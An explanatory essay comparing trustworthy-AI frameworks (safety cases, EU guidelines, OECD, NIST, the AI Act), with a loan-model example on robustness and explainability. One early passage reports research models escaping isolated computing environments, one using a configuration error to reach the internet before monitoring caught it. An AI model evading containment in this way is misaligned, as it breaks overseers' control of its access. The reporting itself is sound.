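The bank might claim, for example, that its model will get no more than 12% of next year's decisions wrong. Its argument could be that next year's applicants will resemble those in its tests, where the model got 10% wrong, and that staff will notice if they don't. The evidence would be the test results and the monitoring records. A critic can then challenge a particular step, perhaps by pointing out that the bank is about to open branches in another region.

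A safety case organises evidence from audits, red teams and other mechanisms, and it is only as good as that evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Companies also document their practices to show that they comply with the law. Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices align with the Code and with a Californian law. The framework covers how OpenAI assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models after release and, in some cases, during internal use, when a model might get around human oversight.

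These practices focus more narrowly than the 2020 list. They mainly concern safety and security, so they would help little with a complaint that a loan model treats women unfairly.

### When the practice is there but the property is not

A company can carry out a practice even if its system lacks the property that the practice should reveal. Suppose the bank has three employees attack its model for an afternoon and they find nothing. The bank can truthfully say that it ran a red-team exercise, but applicants may still discover the next week which false answers get a loan approved. Brundage and colleagues write that having a red team supports a company's claims only to the extent that the methods are effective and demonstrably used.

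Papademas and colleagues similarly worry that staff with little training in ethics may treat checklists and audits as formalities. This is one form of "ethics washing", in which an organisation advertises principles without changing its behaviour. The researchers' counts of tools don't measure how often this happens.

OpenAI was already using isolated computing environments before the July incident, which showed that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. Isolation failed again in September, when another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, but this time a separate practice, monitoring, detected the failure.

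Outside assessment can also fall short if the assessors see too little. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its safety work from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval.

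OpenAI replies that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The criticism is about access, and nobody has shown that the assessors missed anything. NPR also notes that outside evaluators have already drawn public attention to risks at AI companies. Still, "four outside organisations assessed our safety work" could be true whether they saw nearly everything or very little, so a list that records only whether an assessment took place omits the more important fact of how much the assessors saw.

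Better access would not solve everything. Brundage and colleagues say that verifiable claims are "insufficient to ensure that AI developers will behave responsibly", partly because narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones people care about. The bank, for example, can show that its approval rates are equal more easily than that its lending is fair. Brundage and colleagues add that people may never check claims that they could check. Customers, for instance, choose a bank for its convenience or brand.

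The last reason is that the people harmed may lack power. An audit might prove the bank's claim false, but the applicants it wrongly refused may have no way to make the bank change anything. Brundage and colleagues conclude that regulation has to require evidence for important claims and restrict some uses of AI where there is no way to ensure responsible development.

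## How principle-based guidelines sort values and obligations

Someone the bank wrongly refuses may want a reason and a chance to appeal, even if the model does well in tests. Principle-based guidelines start from claims like these. They include each entry as a value to respect or a duty owed to people, whether or not engineers have a technique for it. Human oversight can therefore have a full entry in a guideline, although Liu and colleagues left it to a chapter on future directions.

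If the bank's model is so complex that nobody can say why it refused an applicant, a technical survey treats this as a research gap, but under the European guidelines the bank still has an obligation to the applicant. In *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024) compare three sets of guidelines and note that other measures, such as records of the data and processes behind the model or an audit of them, may then have to make up for the missing explanation.

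### The European guidelines, layer by layer

According to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version in April 2019. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

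The top layer of the guidelines consists of four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why). These resemble five principles that Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed in 2018, which Kennedy-Mayo and Gord also list. The guidelines omit the fifth, beneficence (the duty to do good), but the next layer includes some of it as a requirement about well-being.

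The middle layer consists of seven requirements, each with three or four sub-headings.

| Requirement | Sub-headings |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; quality and integrity of data; access to data |
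| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias; accessibility; participation by stakeholders |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability; social impact; society and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditability; minimising and reporting negative impacts; trade-offs; redress |

The bottom layer describes methods for meeting the requirements. The technical methods include building rules into a system's design, explanation techniques and testing. The non-technical methods include regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, education and diverse design teams.

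This document therefore contains all three kinds of list. The principles and most of the requirements are values and obligations. The technical methods are the kind that Li and colleagues classify in their survey, and certification is a mechanism in Brundage and colleagues' sense.

The layers don't fully separate the three kinds. Accuracy is a property of the bank's model, auditability depends on the records the bank keeps, and redress is something a refused applicant can demand, yet all three are sub-headings. Comparisons with other frameworks also depend on which layer is used. For example, explainability is not one of the seven requirements, but it is a sub-heading under transparency.

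The expert group added a list of questions that developers could use to check their own systems. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019, and the group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The list is close to a mechanism, but it is a self-assessment. The bank's answers give a refused applicant no evidence about its system unless the bank shows them to someone who can check them.

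### How reviewers count agreement

By 2019 there were so many guidelines that researchers began to review them in bulk. The most influential review, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), collected 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. One researcher tagged every relevant passage with a short label, or code, which produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the codes into 13 categories and merged two into others, leaving 11.

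Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Jobin and colleagues conclude that a global convergence is emerging around these five clusters. Beneficence appears in 41 documents, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

The amount of convergence depends on how broadly the clusters are defined. The transparency cluster includes explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. If one company promises to publish its source code and another promises to explain its decisions in plain language, both count towards the 73 for transparency, although they have promised different things. If the researchers had separated explanation from disclosure, justice and fairness might well have come first.

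The justice cluster is broader still, with 16 codes that range from non-discrimination to accessibility and redress, while dignity has only one. Having more codes makes a principle more likely to be counted in a document, although privacy appears in 47 documents with just two codes.

The cluster names also come partly from the reviewers, who drew on the ethics literature when they grouped the codes. A company that wrote only about "security" therefore counts as supporting non-maleficence. The codes include safety and security, which overlap with robustness, but not robustness itself.

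Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, whose eight groups of demands Toreini and colleagues used, examined 36 prominent documents and found 47 principles in them. They grouped these under eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of that theme's principles. By this measure, fairness and non-discrimination appears in all 36 documents.

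If a guideline required only that refused applicants be able to appeal, Jobin and colleagues would count it under justice and fairness, because their codes for that cluster include challenge and redress. Fjeld and colleagues would count it under accountability, where they put the ability to appeal. Both choices are reasonable, but the percentages for "fairness" in the two reviews measure different things.

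The 84 documents are not all independent, since they include three annual reports from one research institute, AI Now, and two versions of the same guidelines from the engineering association IEEE. The word "global" in the conclusion also slightly overstates the sample's reach. More than a third of the documents come from the United States and the United Kingdom, the search covered only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and no African or South American country appears except through international bodies.

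### The OECD's principles and NIST's characteristics

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI that governments agreed between them. It has five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, which covers fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
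- accountability

The wording shows that these principles are mostly duties. Under the transparency principle, for example, "AI actors" (the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate a system) should give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. The robustness principle instead describes how AI systems themselves should behave.

The qualifications make the extent of the duty to explain depend partly on the available techniques. AI actors should explain in plain language what led to a decision "where feasible and useful", and the information they give should be consistent with the state of the art. If nobody had a good method of explanation, the bank would still have the duty but would have to do less to fulfil it.

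In May 2024, the OECD revised its AI Principles, partly to address generative AI. It also moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the robustness principle to the accountability principle, which it judged the most appropriate place for them. Comparing the OECD's robustness principle with another list will therefore give different results depending on the version used.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took another approach in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, the entries are seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

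| Characteristic | What NIST means by it |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence confirms that the system suits its intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully |
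| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with it can get information about it and its outputs; NIST gives no definition of accountability here |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means in context |
| Privacy-enhanced | Values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control guide its design and use |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users address harmful bias and discrimination, out of concern for equality and equity |

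NIST's list is part of a policy document, but most of its entries describe systems. NIST takes its definitions of reliability, robustness, accuracy and safety from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. An engineer could turn several entries into tests, but others depend on people. NIST calls all seven characteristics socio-technical, and adds that accountability and transparency also concern the internal workings of an AI system and its external setting.

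NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. It draws "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the rest because accountability and transparency relate to all of them.

The pairings shorten the list, but they can hide a failure. Suppose the bank publishes a full description of its model but gives nobody the job of correcting wrongful refusals. The bank would be transparent but not accountable, so a single tick for "accountable and transparent" would be half wrong. NIST reasonably joins the two because accountability presupposes transparency, but transparency does not presuppose accountability.

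Transparency could just as easily have gone with explainability and interpretability, the next pair. Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST groups the three together as distinct characteristics. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why. NIST acknowledges that "fair, with harmful bias managed" also joins two different things. For example, a system whose predictions are roughly balanced between groups may still be unusable for people with certain disabilities.

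NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict and that measuring a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it. The bank might learn that a simpler model would be easier to explain but would get 20 more applications wrong. It would still have to decide whether the easier explanations justify the additional errors.

### What happened when the principles became law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk instead of by principle. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it has four risk levels, from unacceptable, which the Act bans, to minimal or no risk. Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is high-risk, so the bank's model would fall under the strictest rules short of a ban.

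Several of the expert group's requirements became articles about high-risk systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists articles on human oversight, on data governance, and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also give information to the organisations that deploy their systems, and a separate article sets transparency duties for some lower-risk systems.

The other requirements are harder to find in the Act. It covers much of accountability through duties to manage risks, keep logs, write technical documentation, assess conformity and monitor systems after sale, but no article makes accountability a general duty. It addresses fairness mainly through its rules on data, which require providers to look for biases, and has no general duty to be fair. Privacy depends largely on existing data protection law. Societal and environmental well-being has the least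 binding force, since the Act mostly leaves it to voluntary codes of conduct.

All seven requirements appear together in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. But the recital describes them as non-binding. A court could use it to interpret an unclear article, but the bank would not break the law just by ignoring the recital.

What the articles share is mainly that they require a particular organisation to do something that an authority could later check. Whether engineers could already measure a principle is a weaker explanation for what lawmakers kept. It fits robustness and well-being, but not human oversight, which has an article even though the technical surveys mostly leave it out. A law can require a bank to put a competent person in charge of its model without using a metric.

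Many of these duties do not apply yet. The bans on eight practices took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but Dhiman reports that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Stand-alone systems such as credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. The package also added a ninth ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

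So in December 2026 the bank knows roughly what the law will require of its model and has about a year before it must comply, but it needs more detail than the articles contain. Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail by translating the articles into technical specifications. A company that follows them can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act they cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave the delay as a main reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties.

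NIST was also still revising its framework in the second half of 2026. The framework is voluntary, but laws can give it legal effect. Colorado's original AI law recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, as Dhiman notes, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### Whether the agreement is real

Early critics doubted that the wide agreement among the guidelines meant much. In 2019, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that broad principles can hide deep political and moral disagreements. He added that AI development lacks much of what makes principles work in medicine, including a common aim and enforced professional duties. The same year, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued that principles general enough for everyone to accept give little guidance when they conflict, and that researchers should study those conflicts directly.

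The review by Jobin and colleagues contains good evidence for this objection, although its headline finding is convergence. It found that guidelines rarely define responsibility or accountability, and that they name very different parties as responsible, including developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". The guidelines also differ on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.

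Disagreements between guidelines sometimes reflect the interests of the organisations that wrote them. To make AI more transparent, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, while most proposals for technical solutions come from the private sector. Companies mention discrimination much less often than fairness or bias, perhaps because discrimination is usually illegal.

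Some proposals also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets might make a loan model less biased, but the bank would have to collect more personal data, and other guidelines recommend giving people more control over their data. Two organisations could both endorse fairness and privacy and still disagree about whether the bank should collect the data.

Defenders can reply that most law begins with agreement on words. Smuha, who coordinated the expert group's work, described the guidelines in 2019 as part of a "continuous journey" towards a framework for governing AI, and the AI Act followed five years later. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord report that people see the guidelines as the Act's foundation. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord also use the overlap between the European, OECD and NIST lists to propose a "trustworthiness" section for model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a trained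 model. Without some common vocabulary, a bank that works in several countries would have to define trustworthy AI afresh in each.

The history partly supports this reply. Wording from the guidelines did enter the law, but it's hard to know whether the EU would have regulated much the same things without them. Legislation also left some disagreements unresolved. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but doesn't settle whether a model that gets 10% of loan decisions wrong is accurate enough. Standards bodies, banks and eventually courts will have to decide that.

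## Robustness, reliability, safety and security

To judge whether a loan model that gets 10% of its decisions wrong is good enough, a bank also needs to know how it performs when conditions get worse. Suppose the bank's engineer runs three tests, each with 1,000 applications. The model gets 90% right on ordinary applications, 78% on applications made after a recession, and 60% when applicants can slightly alter the income they state. People discuss such results in terms of robustness, reliability, safety and security, which are different properties but are often treated as much the same. How lists of trustworthy AI group these properties can make the same three results look better or worse.

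### What the four terms mean

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Engineers often write it as a probability, R(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time until the first failure under those conditions. This probability depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If every wrong decision counts, and errors are independent, the loan model has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of processing ten applications without failure. The bank might more sensibly define a failure as a month in which accuracy falls below 85%.

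Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or conditions change. If the bank specified its model only for normal economic times, a bad month during a recession would count against the model's robustness but not its reliability. Older software textbooks make a similar distinction. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) includes definitions in which reliable software performs its functions under stated conditions, while robust software reacts appropriately to abnormal ones. An appropriate reaction could be to stop and call a loan officer, so a program can be robust in this older sense without continuing to do its job.

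Safety is the avoidance of harm to people, property or the environment. It has no single formula, but the closest measure is risk, which the EU's AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A wrong decision about a €500 loan lowers accuracy as much as one about a family's mortgage, but it carries less risk because the potential harm is less severe.

Security is protection against people who deliberately interfere with a system or take something from it. Engineers assess it against a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Security overlaps with robustness when an attack causes the model to make errors, but not all attacks do. Li and colleagues point out that stealing a model does not directly change how it behaves, though the thief can study the copy to design better attacks.

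### Altered inputs and changed populations

Researchers commonly divide robustness into adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise by themselves. The adversarial kind has a formal definition. Let f be the model, x an application and δ a change to that application. The model is robust at x, for changes up to size ε, if

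f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. If x states an income of €30,000 and ε is €300, the model has to give the same decision for every income from €29,700 to €30,300, with everything else unchanged. A single exception breaks the condition, even if no applicant would ever enter that figure.

A common measure of a model's robustness is the smallest change to an input that flips the decision. Li and colleagues describe two ways to set bounds on it. If a tester finds that adding €500 to an amount in an application turns a refusal into an approval, the smallest such change is at most €500. If a mathematical proof shows that no change of up to €200 has this effect, the smallest change is more than €200. When an application has dozens of fields, testers can't try every combination of changes, so failed attacks alone do not prove that the model is robust.

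The formal condition requires only that decisions stay the same, so a model that refuses everyone satisfies it even if many of its decisions are wrong. Testers therefore often report the share of cases that a model gets right under every allowed change, such as the engineer's 60%. Of the 900 applications that the model originally got right, 300 have at least one small alteration that makes it go wrong. The 60% is a worst case rather than a forecast. Someone whom the model already approves has no reason to understate their income, so some of those 300 errors would happen only through a typing mistake.

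In the recession test, nobody alters an application. Instead, different people apply, or the same kinds of people become less likely to repay. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the gap in accuracy as the usual measure of robustness to such a shift in the data:

gap = accuracy on ordinary data − accuracy on the new data.

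For the bank, this gap is 90 − 78, or 12 percentage points. It is an average over many applications, whereas the adversarial condition must hold for every allowed change to each application. The correct answers can also change. A hotel worker earning €30,000 may be a good risk one year and a poor one the next, and a model that keeps giving her the same decision will then be wrong.

An algorithm's ability to withstand small changes is weak evidence that it will do well on unseen data, and vice versa. Li and colleagues cite research in which algorithms that withstood small changes also did better on unseen data. Other research they cite found that adversarial training, which teaches a model with manipulated examples, made it less accurate on ordinary test data.

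### Which lists would call the model robust

The lists put the recession and the altered incomes under different headings. The last row follows Nolte and colleagues' reading of the law.

| List | Recession (78%) | Altered incomes (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Robustness, and also generalisation | Robustness |
| Liu and colleagues | Safety and robustness | Safety and robustness |
| NIST | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient |
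| European guidelines | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Brundage and colleagues | No heading, but an audit could check it | No heading, but red teams and bounties could find it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity |

None of them sets a passing threshold, so none classifies the model as simply robust or not robust. The headings still affect what a reader would notice. Someone using NIST's list could judge the model fairly reliable but rather insecure. However, NIST's "resilient" also covers unexpected events, so the recession could arguably go there too.

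The European guidelines put security, fallback plans and accuracy under one requirement, so a single grade for it could hide the 60% behind the 90%. The bank could also improve its grade without changing the model, for example by having loan officers take over whenever monitoring detects a recession. That would make the bank's lending more robust without making the model more robust. Liu and colleagues' pairing could lead readers to assume that a model that withstands attacks is safe, when it may not be.

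Under the mechanism-focused approach of Brundage and colleagues, the bank would first have to make a claim that someone could check. The engineer's tests are consistent with the claim that the model stays above 75% accuracy in a recession like the last one. But if the engineer allowed applicants to adjust their income by 1%, the tests contradict the claim that accuracy stays above 75% under that change.

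Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is relative, so one has to specify both the aspect of performance that should stay stable (the "robustness of what") and the changes it should survive (the "robustness to what"). Adversarial attacks, for example, matter greatly for a self-driving car but perhaps not for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. *Lost in Vagueness* also reports that an existing standard describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do.

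Whether a system counts as robust also depends on which aspect of its performance is measured. Suppose the bank's 100 errors in ordinary times are 50 wrongful refusals and 50 loans to people who default. After the recession there are 220 errors, made up of 50 wrongful refusals and 170 bad loans. The bank's shareholders would say that performance had collapsed, but the number of people wrongly refused has not changed.

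### Whether a reliable model is a safe one

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief responding to the International AI Safety Report written by 96 experts, argues that tests of a model can't establish safety, because safety is a property of the whole system of software, people and procedures around the model. The brief draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering. Leveson argues that reliability used to be a good stand-in for safety because most accidents came from parts that failed, but that many accidents now happen in systems whose parts all work reliably.

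Dobbe uses facial recognition to show that reliability is not sufficient for safety. Someone who wants to persecute a group can do more harm with an accurate system than with a poor one. Even if misuse is treated as a separate problem, an accurate system can cause harm without malice. Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment almost perfectly, and the bank lends to people who will repay only by selling their homes. The model worked as intended, but the bank was wrong to consider only who would repay.

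Dobbe uses weather prediction in aviation to argue that reliability is not necessary. A wrong forecast may cause harm, but it is usually acceptable because real-time measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. By the same reasoning, the 60% result might do little damage at a bank that checks every stated income against payslips.

People who test models can accept both cases and still defend their work. Aviation tolerates unreliable forecasts because its instruments are dependable and its pilots are well trained, so it still needs reliability in other parts of the system. Someone also has to measure how often the forecasts are wrong to know how much backup the pilots need. In this view, testers offer a result as only one part of a safety argument.

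The International AI Safety Report is closer to this position than Dobbe's title suggests. It acknowledges that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and describes system safety as including organisational structures and human factors. Dobbe objects that the report gives this point too little attention and leaves it out of the executive summary.

The disagreement is sharper over general-purpose models, whose developers can't foresee every system that will contain them. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and suggests that simpler models may suit many safety-critical settings better. Testers could answer that fixing a fault in a general-purpose model may help every product built on it. That is a good reason to test models, but it doesn't show that any particular product is safe, and on that point Dobbe seems to be right.

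### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as they are in use. The instructions for use must state a system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Other parts of the Act cover safety as such.

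Nolte and colleagues compare Article 15 with machine learning research and find that the two use different terms. They read "robustness" in the article as concerning unintended causes of failure and "cybersecurity" as concerning deliberate ones, whereas machine learning researchers call both robustness. Evidence of "adversarial robustness" is therefore mainly evidence of what the law calls cybersecurity.

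This boundary is difficult to apply to the bank. One applicant might overstate their income by €300 to fool the model, and another might overstate theirs by the same amount because they misread a payslip. The model receives the same number and makes the same mistake in both cases, but the first would fall under cybersecurity and the second under robustness.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" differently, to mean a system's ability to keep operating as intended when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards. It also argues that the vulnerabilities Article 15 names are a poor fit for AI agents.

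Whether a weakness is labelled a cybersecurity or a robustness problem can have practical consequences. According to *Recital 77* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), some high-risk systems also fall under the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products, and their providers may meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with those rules. This does not apply to the Act's accuracy or robustness requirements, so a provider could have a reason to prefer the cybersecurity label.

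It is also unclear what a provider should test. Article 15 applies to AI systems, while much of the research tests models on their own. Nolte and colleagues discuss assessing each component of a system, but Dobbe's argument also applies here, because components that pass individual tests may still fail together.

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds. The Act effectively leaves these to be developed, since it directs the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. A recital quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so expectations can rise as techniques improve. But if adversarial training would change the bank's results from 90% on ordinary applications and 60% on altered ones to 87% and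 75%, Article 15 does not establish which model is more appropriate.

Lawmakers had a reason to be vague, because the same article covers credit scoring, recruitment and medical devices, and one number could hardly suit them all. They left the detail to standards. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025, the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks, which would have offered little to a bank using a decision tree. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms, more specific standards for each field, and a repository of tests that providers could add to. A standard for lending might then specify how severe a recession a bank should simulate.

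*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is one attempt to turn the article into checks. Assessors establish whether a system has been stress-tested, whether anyone monitors changes in its data, and whether engineers have deliberately introduced faults to test it. The bank's model could pass all three checks with its 60% result, because they concern whether the tests took place more than how well the model did.

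### What a robustness audit would need

An audit goes further than a test, because the auditor judges whether the evidence is good enough to support a particular claim. Providers that breach their obligations under the Act, including those in Article 15, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) sets out what methods for robustness audits should include.

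The review began with 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. Several address problems that the loan model illustrates. An audit should define the disturbances it covers and justify what it leaves out, record how greater robustness affects accuracy or fairness, and check whether a failure comes from the interaction of several components. It should also state how much access the auditor had. An auditor who can only submit applications and read the decisions has weaker grounds for a conclusion than one who can inspect the model and the bank's records.

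Another requirement is a shared vocabulary. Owotogbe and colleagues found that terms such as robustness, reliability and failure have different meanings in engineering, law and organisational work. They want each audit to define its terms and to distinguish robustness from safety, fairness and other properties. A regulator could then see that the bank used "robust" to refer only to recessions, though this would not settle whose definition is best.

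The researchers then surveyed 128 people who work with AI. Respondents agreed in 81% of their 5,504 ratings, and at least 71% of them supported each requirement. Two respondents pointed out that systems often depend on outside suppliers' models, data and services, so the researchers added a 44th requirement. Some respondents warned against confusing auditing with engineering. For example, even if a bank has trained its model to resist altered income figures, the auditor still has to check whether the training worked.

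The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people will agree that audits should use good data and clear definitions, and the survey didn't make respondents choose between requirements when time or money is short. About 57% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience assessing or auditing robustness. The full set of requirements is best read as a careful checklist of what to consider. Nobody has yet tried it in a real audit, and there is no evidence so far that audits based on it catch more failures.

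Scientists describe both systems and studies as robust, so the word can be ambiguous even when they agree on what makes a system robust. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2025 workshop in Hanover with 29 researchers, some of whom worked on trustworthy AI and others on meta-research, the study of how scientists do research. Participants noticed that the word caused confusion, because a robust tool performs stably across different inputs and settings, while a robust study has a sound design. "Reliability" also caused confusion, since some people used it for a system's stable performance and others for its role in improving a wider process, such as reducing human error.

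A study and the model it tests can differ in robustness. If the engineer's test of altered incomes was well designed, the 60% result is robust evidence that the model is fragile. If a vendor tries its model on 20 hand-picked applications and sees no errors, the model may be robust, but the study provides little evidence that it is. Bürger and colleagues add that only a robust study can show that a tool is robust, which helps explain why people confuse the two kinds of robustness. The European guidelines may add to the confusion by listing reproducibility, which scientists usually expect of experiments, under the robustness of the system.

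The workshop is evidence that informed people can get confused, but not of how often they do, because the organisers invited participants through their own networks and the analysis covers only what the groups chose to write down. The suggested remedy takes little effort, however, since an author who writes "robust" only has to say whether the word describes the tool or the study.

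## Explainability, interpretability and transparency

The word "robust" is clear once we know what it describes, but "explainable" and "interpretable" are not, because authors who define both carefully still give them nearly opposite meanings.

### Definitions that nearly swap

NIST associates explainability with how a system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in using the terms the other way round, with interpretability associated with "how" and explainability with "why".

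Suppose the bank's model scores applicants, and the bank refuses those with low scores. The vendor supplies a manual on how the model calculates the score, and the bank sends a refused applicant a letter saying her debts are too high for her income. In NIST's terms, the manual fits best under explainability and the letter under interpretability. The definitions from 2025 reverse these labels. If the bank's contract asks only for "an explainable model", the vendor can reasonably supply either kind of information.

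The swap is not exact, because Paterakis and colleagues require an explanation to be both accurate and easy to understand, and treat interpretability as the second of these requirements. NIST treats explainability and interpretability as separate characteristics that support each other. "How" and "why" are also hard to separate. "You scored 60 and the cut-off is 67" answers both questions, though not very helpfully. Paterakis and colleagues mix the two themselves when they write, shortly before their definitions, that people need to know why a system flagged a transaction as fraudulent, and call this a "level of interpretability".

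Many authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Zhong (2026) reports in *GFGE* that this is particularly common in surveys and applied work, and describes two other positions. Some researchers hold that a model with visible workings can explain its outputs by default, so a one-page table of points for scoring applicants would be enough to explain every refusal. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable but that interpretable models may not be explainable. They might object that the table shows how many points an applicant loses for her debts, but not whether debts are a good reason to refuse her.

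### A decision, a model or a whole process

The terms are easier to separate by what the information is about, which could be one decision, the model in general, or everything the organisation did from collecting data to using the results. Li and colleagues define explainability as understanding how a model makes decisions and reserve transparency for disclosure about the system's whole life cycle.

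The European guidelines use "transparency" more broadly, to include explainability, traceability (records of the data and processes behind a decision) and communication (telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can do). NIST's transparency also covers the life cycle, including who made which decisions after deployment, but it does not include explainability. An earlier NIST draft taxonomy (NIST, 2021) used the term much more narrowly, for whether a model's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance.

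Suppose the bank now gives the refused applicant feature weights, which are numbers showing how much each of her answers raised or lowered her score. It also gives an auditor a record of how the team built the model, and publishes a notice that it uses AI to assess loans. None of the lists discusses exactly these items, so the table gives the closest term.

| List | Feature weights | Record of how the team built the model | Public notice |
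|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Explainability, or interpretability if the bank adds what they mean for her | Transparency | Transparency |
| Li and colleagues | Explainability | Transparency | Transparency |
| European guidelines | Explainability, within transparency | Traceability, within transparency | Communication, within transparency |
| Paterakis and colleagues | Explainability of the model's output | Explainability of the data, analysis set-up and learning process | No clear place |

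The last row differs because Paterakis and colleagues want developers to explain the whole workflow. They complain that most methods focus mainly on a model's outputs, and they list 112 questions that users might ask about every part of the work, from the data to the quality of the finished model. They therefore use "missing explainability" mostly for what Li and colleagues call missing transparency.

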